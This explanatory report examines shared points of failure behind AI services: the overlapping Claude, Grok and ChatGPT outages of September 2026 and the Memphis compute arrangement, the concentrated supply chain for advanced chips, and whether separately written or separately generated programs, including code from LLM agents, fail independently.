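Some uniformity is unavoidable because two computers can exchange encrypted messages only if they use the same method. Most of the internet therefore relies on a few cryptographic standards. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. A mathematical weakness affects every program that uses the method, even correctly written ones,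 so buying from several vendors gives no protection.

The US standards agency NIST had already published replacement standards in 2024, designed to protect against future quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the weaknesses do not affect those standards, and both companies now plan to switch to them in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended. In 2025, NIST had also chosen a backup encryption method that relies on different mathematics, in case someone breaks the main method. The backup keeps response diversity in reserve, since almost everyone can use one method at a time while a different one is ready.

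Even with a replacement available, the change takes time because organisations have to find every device and program that uses the old method, and some equipment is hard to update. If the old encryption becomes breakable, the new standards won't protect messages already intercepted and stored.

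## The overlapping failure of Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

Many companies keep a second AI developer's model as a backup, much as NIST chose a second encryption method. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all had trouble at the same time. ChatGPT's failure looks unrelated to the other two. But SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) belongs to SpaceX, and Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX in Memphis, Tennessee, where an outage took Grok offline, so Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason.

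### The timeline

WIRED and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) give the following times (US Pacific) and explanations, based on the companies' status pages and statements.

| Service | Start | Recovery | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | an infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | an outage at its Memphis computing centre |
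| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m. | a routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculates that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from OpenAI's first errors to Claude's recovery. OpenAI, however, reported that it had a fix in place after only 34 minutes, though it later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic called its outage partial, and OpenAI said that some users were affected. OpenAI named only ChatGPT and Codex, so companies that called its models through the API may have noticed nothing.

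Reports conflict on which service failed first. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* calls Grok the earliest confirmed failure, but says Claude's outage started seven minutes before Grok's. That gap is too small to show which failed first, because the timing of a company's first notice depends on how quickly its staff spot a problem and post about it.

### One cause or several?

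No company has confirmed a common cause. Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud and Microsoft's cloud reported no outages that day, according to WIRED, which makes a large failure at any of them unlikely. CircleID points out that the services could still have shared something that public status pages don't cover.

A more specific account of the Memphis outage appeared the following week in 杨's *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese article that draws on The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. According to the article, construction work had accidentally disrupted a power line, and SpaceX said the failure took some Grok models offline and affected customers who rent its computing, such as Anthropic and Google. On the day of the outage, SpaceXAI had apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic declined to comment to WIRED and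 has not publicly confirmed that the outage affected it.

Claude's errors affected particular models, which could have resulted from the loss of one site among several or from a software fault. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok. Anthropic may have moved work to other data centres, or it may have been fixing an unrelated problem.

The timing also suggests that the overlap between Claude and Grok needs an explanation more than ChatGPT's does. Suppose each of the three services has one incident a week, at a random time within a 50-hour working week. The chance that Grok's incident starts within seven minutes of Claude's is about 0.5%. Claude and Grok then both had problems for 166 minutes, and the chance that a 34-minute ChatGPT incident overlaps with that period is about 7%. These percentages are rough, because the rate of one incident a week is invented and people only do this kind of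 calculation after noticing a coincidence. The most likely explanation is that one power failure hit Claude and Grok while OpenAI had an unrelated fault.

### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would use all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis for its own models. The site gave Anthropic 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. Data Center Richness' *Anthropic's AI Capacity Breakthrough* notes that Claude's users had been complaining for weeks about usage limits, and that Elon Musk said SpaceXAI no longer needed the site because it had moved its training to the nearby Colossus 2.

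SpaceX may also have had trouble using Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of delays on the links to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and of a mixture of chip generations. Both are serious problems for training one model across many machines, but they probably matter less for answering customers' requests, since each request needs relatively few chips.

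The arrangement soon spread beyond one building. According to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic had capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, and SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. If Claude and Grok shared a building in September, it was probably Colossus II. They could also have been in separate buildings that shared a power supply. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that two of the cluster's three data centres are off the grid and powered by a single gas plant across the state line in Mississippi.

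SpaceX built quickly, partly by leaving out much of the usual redundancy. It opened its first data centre, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. According to 杨's sources, the first two centres started with a fraction of the backup equipment that other large cloud companies install, so one faulty part could stop a whole cluster. Drecksler (2026), summarising another report by The Information, writes that the sites ran for months without backup power or cooling. New managers have since begun adding both and testing more before they open a site, which will probably slow expansion. Some of the harm from the missing redundancy may have fallen on a competitor's customers.

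Anthropic's rent to SpaceX has also grown, according to the company filings compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs. By October, it had agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion in total, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other.

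That clause creates a different kind of risk than a power failure does. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX capacity could end before Anthropic's longer-term supplies from other companies arrive. Claude's users might then face tighter limits for months rather than hours. Grok would not suffer, and might benefit from the extra machines.

### What a customer can see

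A company that uses Claude sends its requests to an Anthropic internet address. Anthropic's software passes each request to a data centre with spare capacity, and the choice can change from hour to hour. The answer doesn't show which data centre produced it. If the company uses Grok as its backup, it sees a different address, contract and bill, even if both requests go to the same data centre.

Financial filings help buyers only a little. SpaceX argued to the US securities regulator that it did not have to file its contracts with Anthropic, partly because either side could end them with 90 days' notice. Its later reports mention a "Customer B" that supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. Bloomberg identified Customer B as Anthropic only on 29 October, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A careful buyer could have learned from the May announcement that Anthropic used Memphis, but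 not how many of the buyer's own requests went there, unless a contract or rule required Anthropic to disclose it.

Shared dependence on other suppliers can be just as hard to see. Anthropic's report *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service* attributes two and a half hours of disruption in October 2025 to an error at an "upstream provider" that exposed a weakness in Anthropic's systems. It doesn't name the provider, so customers could not check whether their backups used the same one.

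By contrast, the cause was clear in November 2025, when a failure at Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, the social network X and thousands of other sites. Cloudflare keeps copies of websites on servers around the world and shields the originals from floods of traffic. MPR News' *Cloudflare resolves outage that impacted thousands, ChatGPT, X and more* (2025) cites an information technology professor who says 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare. The shared part was a network service, unrelated to AI models or chips. Two developers with separate data centres can still fail together if customers reach both through the same network company.

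Google shows that renting from the same landlord need not mean failing with it. Measured AI reports that Google had contracted for about 110,000 GPUs in the cluster, but Google recorded no Gemini incident on 3 September. Google owns far more computing than that elsewhere, so it could probably lose Memphis without its customers noticing. (It may also not have been using the site for Gemini.)

### Cursor and the use of several models

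Cursor, a coding tool, offers models from several developers. It still had an outage on 3 September, which it blamed on Grok and Claude, according to 9to5Google.

Using several suppliers makes a service more reliable only if one supplier can replace another. Suppose two models are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. A task that can use either model fails 0.01% of the time. A task that needs both, perhaps because one writes code and the other checks it, fails 1.99% of the time, about twice as often as with a single model. A long programming task started with Claude falls between these cases, since another model is available but someone has to switch to it.

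Cursor's ties to Memphis went beyond its choice of models. Measured AI lists it among the companies that train models there, and Cape Fear Advisors note that SpaceX has filed a merger agreement with it. Claude, Grok and Cursor's own models therefore depended to some degree on SpaceX's data centres.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause weakens a backup. The beta-factor model, which nuclear engineers developed in the 1970s for duplicate safety equipment, divides each part's downtime in two. A share β has causes that stop all the parts together, and the rest has causes that stop one part at a time. If each of n providers is down a fraction q of the time, then

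Fraction of time when all are down = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The first term is the downtime from shared causes. The second is the chance that separate failures happen to coincide.

For two providers that are each down 1% of the time, a β of zero gives the same 53 minutes of joint downtime a year as before. If a tenth of each one's downtime has a shared cause, the first term is 0.1% of the year, or 8.8 hours. Each provider is down for other reasons 0.9% of the time, and those failures coincide for 0.0081% of the year, or 43 minutes. The total is about 9.5 hours. Adding a third provider with the same shared cause reduces the 43 minutes to 23 seconds but leaves the 8.8 hours unchanged.

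| Share of downtime with a common cause (β) | Two providers, all down per year | Three providers, all down per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |
| 50% | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| 100% | 88 hours | 88 hours |

A buyer with two providers and a β of 10% could halve β by choosing a backup with fewer links to its main supplier. That would cut joint downtime from 9.5 to 5.2 hours a year, a reduction about six times as large as that from adding a third provider that shares the common cause. Adding a third provider that doesn't share the common cause would help more. It would be down for only 1% of the 9.5 hours, leaving the buyer without any service for about six minutes a year.

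If the Memphis outage stopped both Claude and Grok, they were down together for 166 minutes from one cause. Assuming each is down 1% of the year, one such event every year would put β at about 3%. Both would be down at the same time for about 3.6 hours a year, four times as long as if their failures were independent. But nobody can estimate β for AI developers reliably from a single incident with a disputed cause. A reliable estimate requires a long record of failures and their causes, and AI developers often publish only a phrase such as "infrastructure issue".

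The model also assumes that one provider's failure never causes another's, which may be wrong for AI. ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's, so some of Claude's users had probably moved to ChatGPT by then. OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention extra demand, and there is no evidence that Claude's failure led to ChatGPT's. If it did, the failures would be linked even though the companies shared no equipment.

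### Counting outages from user reports

Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, analysed 3.72 million problem reports from American users about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. It counts a day as a serious disruption if a service gets more than ten times its median daily reports. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

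Claude accounts for 39 of those 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. This is weak evidence that AI services in general became less reliable, and not very strong evidence that Claude did. Claude had hardly any reports in early 2025 because it had far fewer users, and those months lowered the median that Ookla compared the busier months with.

If a service has a million users and one in 100,000 reports a problem on an ordinary day, it gets ten reports a day. If it grows to 11 million users near the end of the period, it gets 110 reports on an ordinary day. That is more than ten times its median for the period, so Ookla's method counts every such day as a serious disruption, even though the service is as reliable as before. ChatGPT benefits from the method, because its median was already high and only a very large outage exceeds ten times that number. It had four of the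 five days with the most reports in the data, including one with about 68,000, but only two of the 51 disruption days in early 2026.

User reports also can't identify causes, and people sometimes blame the wrong service. On 3 September, Downdetector also showed a spike for Gemini, although 9to5Google noted that Gemini had never reported an outage. Many business failures are probably missing from the data too, because software that calls a model through an API doesn't submit user reports when a call fails.

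Two services having trouble on the same day is also poor evidence of a shared cause. Claude had disruptions on 39 of the 90 days in early 2026, or 43%. Even if Gemini's seven disruption days were unrelated to Claude's, about three would be expected to fall on the same dates. Estimating β would require the hour each failure began and a reliable account of its cause.

### Switching to a backup

A second contract doesn't help until the customer's work can run on the second model. Ticong lists what has to be ready in advance. The software needs instructions for detecting a failure and redirecting requests. The second model needs permission to use the same files and tools, and its API may require a different request format. An agent halfway through a task also needs a record of what the first model has done. Companies often refine their prompts (the written instructions they give a model) by trial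 and error with one model, and the same wording may work less well with another.

The delay can use up much of the benefit. Here is how long a company that relied on Claude would have been without service on 3 September, if each outage had stopped all its work and ChatGPT had been down only until 8:17:

| Backup | Time to switch | Time without service |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 173 minutes |
| Grok | immediate | 166 minutes |
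| Grok | one hour | 173 minutes |
| ChatGPT | immediate | 34 minutes |
| ChatGPT | one hour | 94 minutes |

Even an instant switch to Grok would have gained only the seven minutes before Grok failed too. ChatGPT would have been a much more useful backup, because its outage that morning was short and began later.

Ticong recommends that companies temporarily remove their main model from a workflow and check that employees can finish the same task with the backup. This is a good test of prompts, permissions and software, but it can't show whether the backup has enough capacity in a real outage, because everyone else still uses their usual supplier during the test.

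In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had outages on the same day. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests pushed Perplexity over its capacity. Some of the surge may have come from people who could not use ChatGPT, though the article does not establish this.

Anthropic receives 55% of company spending on models, so a failure there would be much harder to absorb. If its competitors could all handle 20% more than their usual business, they could take on work equal to 9% of the market, or about a sixth of Anthropic's share. About five in six of its customers would be unable to get capacity elsewhere, even if they all had backups that had passed every test.

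A customer can avoid this by paying a second developer to reserve capacity, but those machines then sit idle on most days, which gives up part of the saving from pooling. Spare machines are also hard to find. SpaceX told the securities regulator that it did not depend on Anthropic's business, partly because it could easily find other tenants given "the shortage of frontier AI compute capacity".

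## Advanced AI chips: inputs with one supplier

Computing capacity is scarce partly because few companies can make the chips. Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps, and one company does all or most of the work at some of them. A failure at one of those steps would be very different from the outages of 2026, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Most of the harm would come from being unable to make new chips for years.

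### From a design to a working chip

Nvidia designs about 70% of the AI chips sold, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Design is probably the easiest step to replace. AMD, Google, Amazon and others have working alternatives, and customers can switch if they adapt their software and the new supplier has chips to spare.

Chip factories use light to print patterns on silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. The German company Zeiss is its only supplier for some of the mirrors, according to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*.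 ASML also has 98.7% of the market for the best machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.

The next step is manufacturing. Counterpoint Research estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC took 75% of contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung took 6.4% and China's SMIC 5%. That gives an effective number of suppliers of about 1.7. This figure includes simple chips, and the number for advanced AI chips is probably closer to one. Samsung and Intel had chips of the newest generation (2 nm) on the market by early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But Counterpoint notes that Samsung still has to improve its yield, the share of chips that work. A designer also has to rework a chip made for TSMC's process before another company can manufacture it.

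AI processors also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which only three companies supply in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%. Samsung had 21% one quarter earlier, so buyers can shift between these suppliers within months. The memory makers also buy EUV machines (S&P Global, 2026), so a long stoppage at ASML would affect both processors and memory.

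Finally, a packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC also leads in packaging. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company's expansion is turning Taibao, a town of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases.

| Step | Companies that can do it now | Rough time to find a substitute |
|---|---|---|
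| Design | several | months to adopt another company's chip, two or three years to design a new one |
| EUV machines | ASML | more than ten years |
| Manufacture | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel some way behind | a year or more to move a design, about five years to build a factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | months for part of the supply, years for a new factory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC and a few smaller firms | about three years to build a plant |

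The shorter times assume that the substitute has spare capacity, which few companies have. TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). If TSMC stopped, the other contract manufacturers would need to quadruple their output to replace it, and most of them cannot make advanced chips.

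The estimate for EUV comes from ASML's history. ASML shipped its first EUV machine in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in commercial production until 2019. China had a prototype by early 2025. TrendForce (2025), summarising a Reuters report, gives an official target of working chips by 2028, with 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues use the late 2030s as their starting point for large-scale commercial use, and experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within a decade. These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier ones are for making working chips, and making a few is much easier than running a factory day and night.

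### Different designs from the same factories

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, which protects them from a flaw in Nvidia's designs or a rise in its prices, but not from the loss of a factory. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC makes the chips of all five of the largest cloud companies, and TSMC makes Nvidia's too. Like the corn brands of 1970, the designs differ in many ways but share a vulnerability, in this case their dependence on one manufacturer.

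China's AI chips depend less on Taiwan, because SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors in China and could continue if Taiwan's factories stopped. But SMIC's most advanced process is 7 nm, which TSMC reached in 2018, and it depends on imported machines. According to Low and colleagues, China bought about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and can expand its 7 nm output only by importing more or building its own. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China had started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the type it needs to expand that output. A month earlier, Low and colleagues had predicted that such Chinese-made machines would reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. For now, Chinese factories could replace very little of the supply lost in Taiwan.

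### Why losing a factory differs from an outage

When Microsoft's gateway failed, customers lost their email within minutes and had it back within about a day. If TSMC's factories stopped, no AI service would fail that day, because all existing AI chips would keep running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026, up from the 15 million reported in January in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

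Suppose the world has 20 million H100 equivalents, a tenth of them fail each year, and normal production would have doubled the total every year. After three years without new chips, the world would have 14.6 million instead of 160 million. That is about a quarter less than users started with, but over 90% less than they had expected. A hospital with a steady workload might manage by paying more, while a developer that planned to train a much larger model could not.

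A stoppage at ASML would take even longer to affect users. Chipmakers could keep using their existing machines as long as they had spare parts and people to service them, so the first effect would be fewer new factories. Failures further up the supply chain leave more time to react but also take longer to repair.

### Short interruptions and the loss of Taiwan

Chip production has survived many interruptions, most of them small compared with the estimated cost of losing Taiwan:

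| Event | Date of event or estimate | Cost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake near Hualien, Taiwan | April 2024 | about $90 million for TSMC | hours to days |
| Shortage of Ukrainian neon | 2022 | higher prices | months |
| US restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge for Nvidia | about three months until a change of policy |
| Loss of Taiwan's supply chain | estimate of September 2026 | $1.6 trillion for the United States | years |
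| War between the US and China over Taiwan | estimate of June 2026 | over 8% of world output | years |

After the earthquake, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours. The neon shortage began when Russia's invasion stopped two Ukrainian companies that made about half of the world's neon for chipmaking lasers. Chipmakers avoided a long shutdown by using their stocks and finding other sources.

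Export controls can last for months or years. The United States reversed its policy on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China, within three months. But no EUV machine has entered China since the Netherlands blocked a sale in 2019, and the factories that would have used one are still several generations behind.

The two large estimates are much less certain. The $1.6 trillion figure comes from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and appears in SETN's *美國AI命脈握在台灣 智庫呼籲白宮勿用關稅找麻煩* (2026). Hudson was arguing against new tariffs on Taiwan's chips, so it had a reason to emphasise how much the United States depends on them. The 8% estimate is Bloomberg's, as reported in TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). It covers the cost of a whole war, not only the loss of chip factories. Germany, for example, would suffer most in the European Union partly because it needs Chinese rare earths.

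Recovery would take years because the world would need new buildings, machines and trained staff all at once. According to Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, ASML's customers already want to place orders as far ahead as 2030, and they are likely to want more machines in 2027 and 2028 than it can deliver. A brief blockade would be more like the earthquake if the factories and their engineers were unharmed.

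### What a second site costs

TSMC's factories in Phoenix, Arizona, are the largest attempt to duplicate Taiwan's production. TSMC chose the site in 2020, and its planned investment has grown from $12 billion to $265 billion. The first factory has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors use that generation. TSMC describes the site's output only as "tens of thousands" of wafers a month, while Zeng (2026) puts the company's monthly target for 3 nm wafers alone at 165,000.

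The second factory shows how long duplication takes. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) announced that construction had begun and that the factory would start making 3 nm chips in 2026. Workers finished the building in 2025, but Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the machines would start to arrive only in the last quarter of 2026. TSMC now aims for volume production in the second half of 2027, about five years after construction began and after it started making 3 nm chips in Taiwan. Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, so a factory can need a year or more to get its production lines ready even with the machines in place, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025).

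Arizona is further behind in packaging. Brown (2026) reports in *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* that TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. Until then, AI processors made in Phoenix need packaging elsewhere, mostly in Taiwan. Their memory comes largely from South Korea. If Taiwan's plants stopped now, Arizona could keep making wafers, but few places could turn them into finished AI chips.

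Estimates of the extra cost vary because they measure different things:

- Building a factory in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TSMC figures in Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*.
- Processing a wafer costs less than 10% more, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*.
- AMD pays between 5 and 20% more for chips from Arizona, according to its chief executive, though Talk Android's *TSMC American-Made Chips Are Great, But They Cost a Lot More* gives only the upper figure.
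- The bank Macquarie put the difference as high as 30%, as Zafar, in *TSMC’s US Chipmaking Costs Can Be 30% Higher*, reports.

TechInsights explains its low figure by noting that equipment makes up more than two thirds of a wafer's cost, and labour less than 2%. But it also says that American labour costs about 200% more, which could add as much as four percentage points to the difference. That leaves about six of the ten points for everything else. If a building costs four times as much in America, it would use up all six points even if it made up only 2% of a Taiwanese wafer's cost. Its actual share seems likely to be higher, so the true difference is probably above 10%.

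Even a 20% increase in wafer costs might not matter much to AI companies. If the wafer accounts for a tenth of an AI chip's final price, that increase raises the chip's price by 2%. The harder problem is that someone has to invest tens of billions of dollars years before the second site is useful.

TSMC's Arizona factories also reduce the risk that one failure will stop all production, even though they don't add a supplier. TSMC owns the factories in both Taiwan and Arizona, so building more in Phoenix doesn't change its market share. An earthquake in Taiwan would not damage the Arizona factories, but a mistake in TSMC's process or a stoppage at ASML could still affect production in both places.

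### When everyone has a backup

In March 2000, a fire stopped production at a Philips chip factory that supplied the phone maker Ericsson. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later, partly because of the fire, left the mobile phone business. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2020) cite this case and ask whether a network is safe if every firm in it arranges sensible backups.

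In their model, each firm needs m different inputs and has n possible suppliers for each one. A supplier is working with probability r, and the link to it (the contract, the shipment, the financing) works with probability x. The firm therefore gets a delivery from any one supplier with probability xr. It can produce only if at least one supplier delivers each input:

Chance that a firm can produce = [1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ]ᵐ

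Its suppliers have suppliers of their own, so the calculation starts with basic materials that are always available (r = 1) and repeats at each stage. With two inputs, two suppliers for each and links that work 90% of the time, the first stage gives (1 − 0.1²)² = 98%. The next stage uses 98% as its r, and the result soon settles at 97%. Weaker links give very different results:

| Chance that a link works | Firms producing after 5 stages | After 15 stages | After very many stages |
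|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 90% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 87% | 81% | 0% |
| 80% | 74% | under 1% | 0% |

In a very long supply chain, if the reliability of links drops from 85% to 84%, the share of firms producing falls from 86% to zero. Backups can make up for the failures at each stage only if reliability is at least 27/32 (about 84.4%). When it is lower, each stage is a little less reliable than the one before, until nothing works. Real supply chains have a limited number of stages, so production would fall steeply around the threshold rather than all at once. With five stages, the same drop stops only about 3% of firms.

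Firms let their links get close to the threshold because each firm spends only as much on reliability as its own profits justify. It ignores the benefit to its customers, and to their customers. If its suppliers are very reliable, it can also neglect some links, because it needs only one delivery of each input. Elliott and colleagues prove that, for a range of costs, firms stop investing right at the threshold. A planner who counted everyone's losses would never stop there, because a little more spending would protect so much production. At the threshold, even a small shock can make production collapse if it weakens all the links at once, as when credit tightens or new trade rules leave firms unsure which deliveries are legal.

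This is a theoretical result, and nobody has measured how close the chip industry is to such a threshold. The model also assumes many small firms, each with at least two suppliers per input. That doesn't describe a chipmaker that needs EUV machines, though it fits the thousands of firms that supply ASML and TSMC better. One extension of the model does apply to AI chips. In it, when one product becomes fragile, everything that depends on it becomes fragile too. Google can have an excellent design and several memory suppliers and still have no chips if a part for ASML's machines is missing.

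### Nexperia and the shortage of cheap chips

A shortage of even simple chips can stop production. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, makes basic transistors and diodes that often cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took powers over the company's major decisions because it feared that production and know-how would leave Europe. Within days, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. By late October, Honda had stopped production at a factory in Mexico. In November, China began to allow some exports again and the Dutch government suspended its order, but the company's European and Chinese operations remained in dispute.

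Other companies make similar parts, so the shortage was much easier to end than the loss of TSMC would be. But carmakers have to test a replacement before using it, which can take months, and the shortage still stopped factories within weeks. AI data centres could have the same problem, since their servers also need cheap chips that control power.

Cheap chips are easy to stockpile. If a factory makes 1,000 cars a day, each with 500 chips at five cents apiece, a 90-day supply costs $2.25 million, while a single lost day costs $30 million in sales if each car sells for $30,000. Stockpiling works badly for AI processors, which cost thousands of dollars each and lose value as soon as a better generation arrives, and a company that can afford a large stock of them would usually rather use them.

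## Do different language models make different mistakes?

Unlike a second chip factory, a second developer's model can help when an AI model gives wrong answers, but only if the two models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote from the same specification, and use the majority answer. Engineers call this N-version programming. In theory, two independent programs that each fail on one input in a thousand both fail on only one in a million. In the 1980s, Airbus used two programs to control the flaps of its A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railways did the same with signals, which turned red when the programs disagreed.

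*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

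Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

Several students made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested whether the angle at one of the points was zero, but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, so students copying from each other can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem lead different people to the same error. Compilers and tests may also catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, which would make the remaining mistakes more alike.

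Voting still helped. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.004% of cases, roughly 18 times less often than single programs. But if failures had been independent, the groups would have failed about 600 times less often.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three former students objected that the task was small and the programming "casual". They pointed to a later UCLA experiment that found only one pair of identical faults among 82. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) treats rules for isolating teams and requiring diversity as part of the method, so on this view a class project had not really tested it.

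In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code, while a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same inputs, which quite different faults can cause. They added that the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA study of 20 programs written at four universities with methods close to UCLA's. Its analysts, who included one of the critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

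That evidence supports Knight and Leveson, though they claimed only that engineers could not assume failures were independent, not that voting was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify that assumption at very high levels of reliability. The usual limit for critical aircraft systems was one failure in a billion hours, so testing a system at that limit would take about 114,000 years to produce one expected failure.

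### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. The agents used 23 models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. In a million random test cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

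Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues call this strong evidence that the method is useful, but most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program. It failed 10,469 times, accounting for 218 of the 387 average failures, and a vote removes those failures whenever the other two programs are right. Voting helped much less with shared mistakes. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of 416 cases each, and no group failed on more than 419. Those groups presumably contained at least two programs with the same fault.

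*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Mixing models mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the prompt. But groups from a single model solved more problems overall (94%), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that qualified.

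### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues made the largest comparison of models from different developers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One, from the AI platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, from Stanford's Helm project, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. They also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

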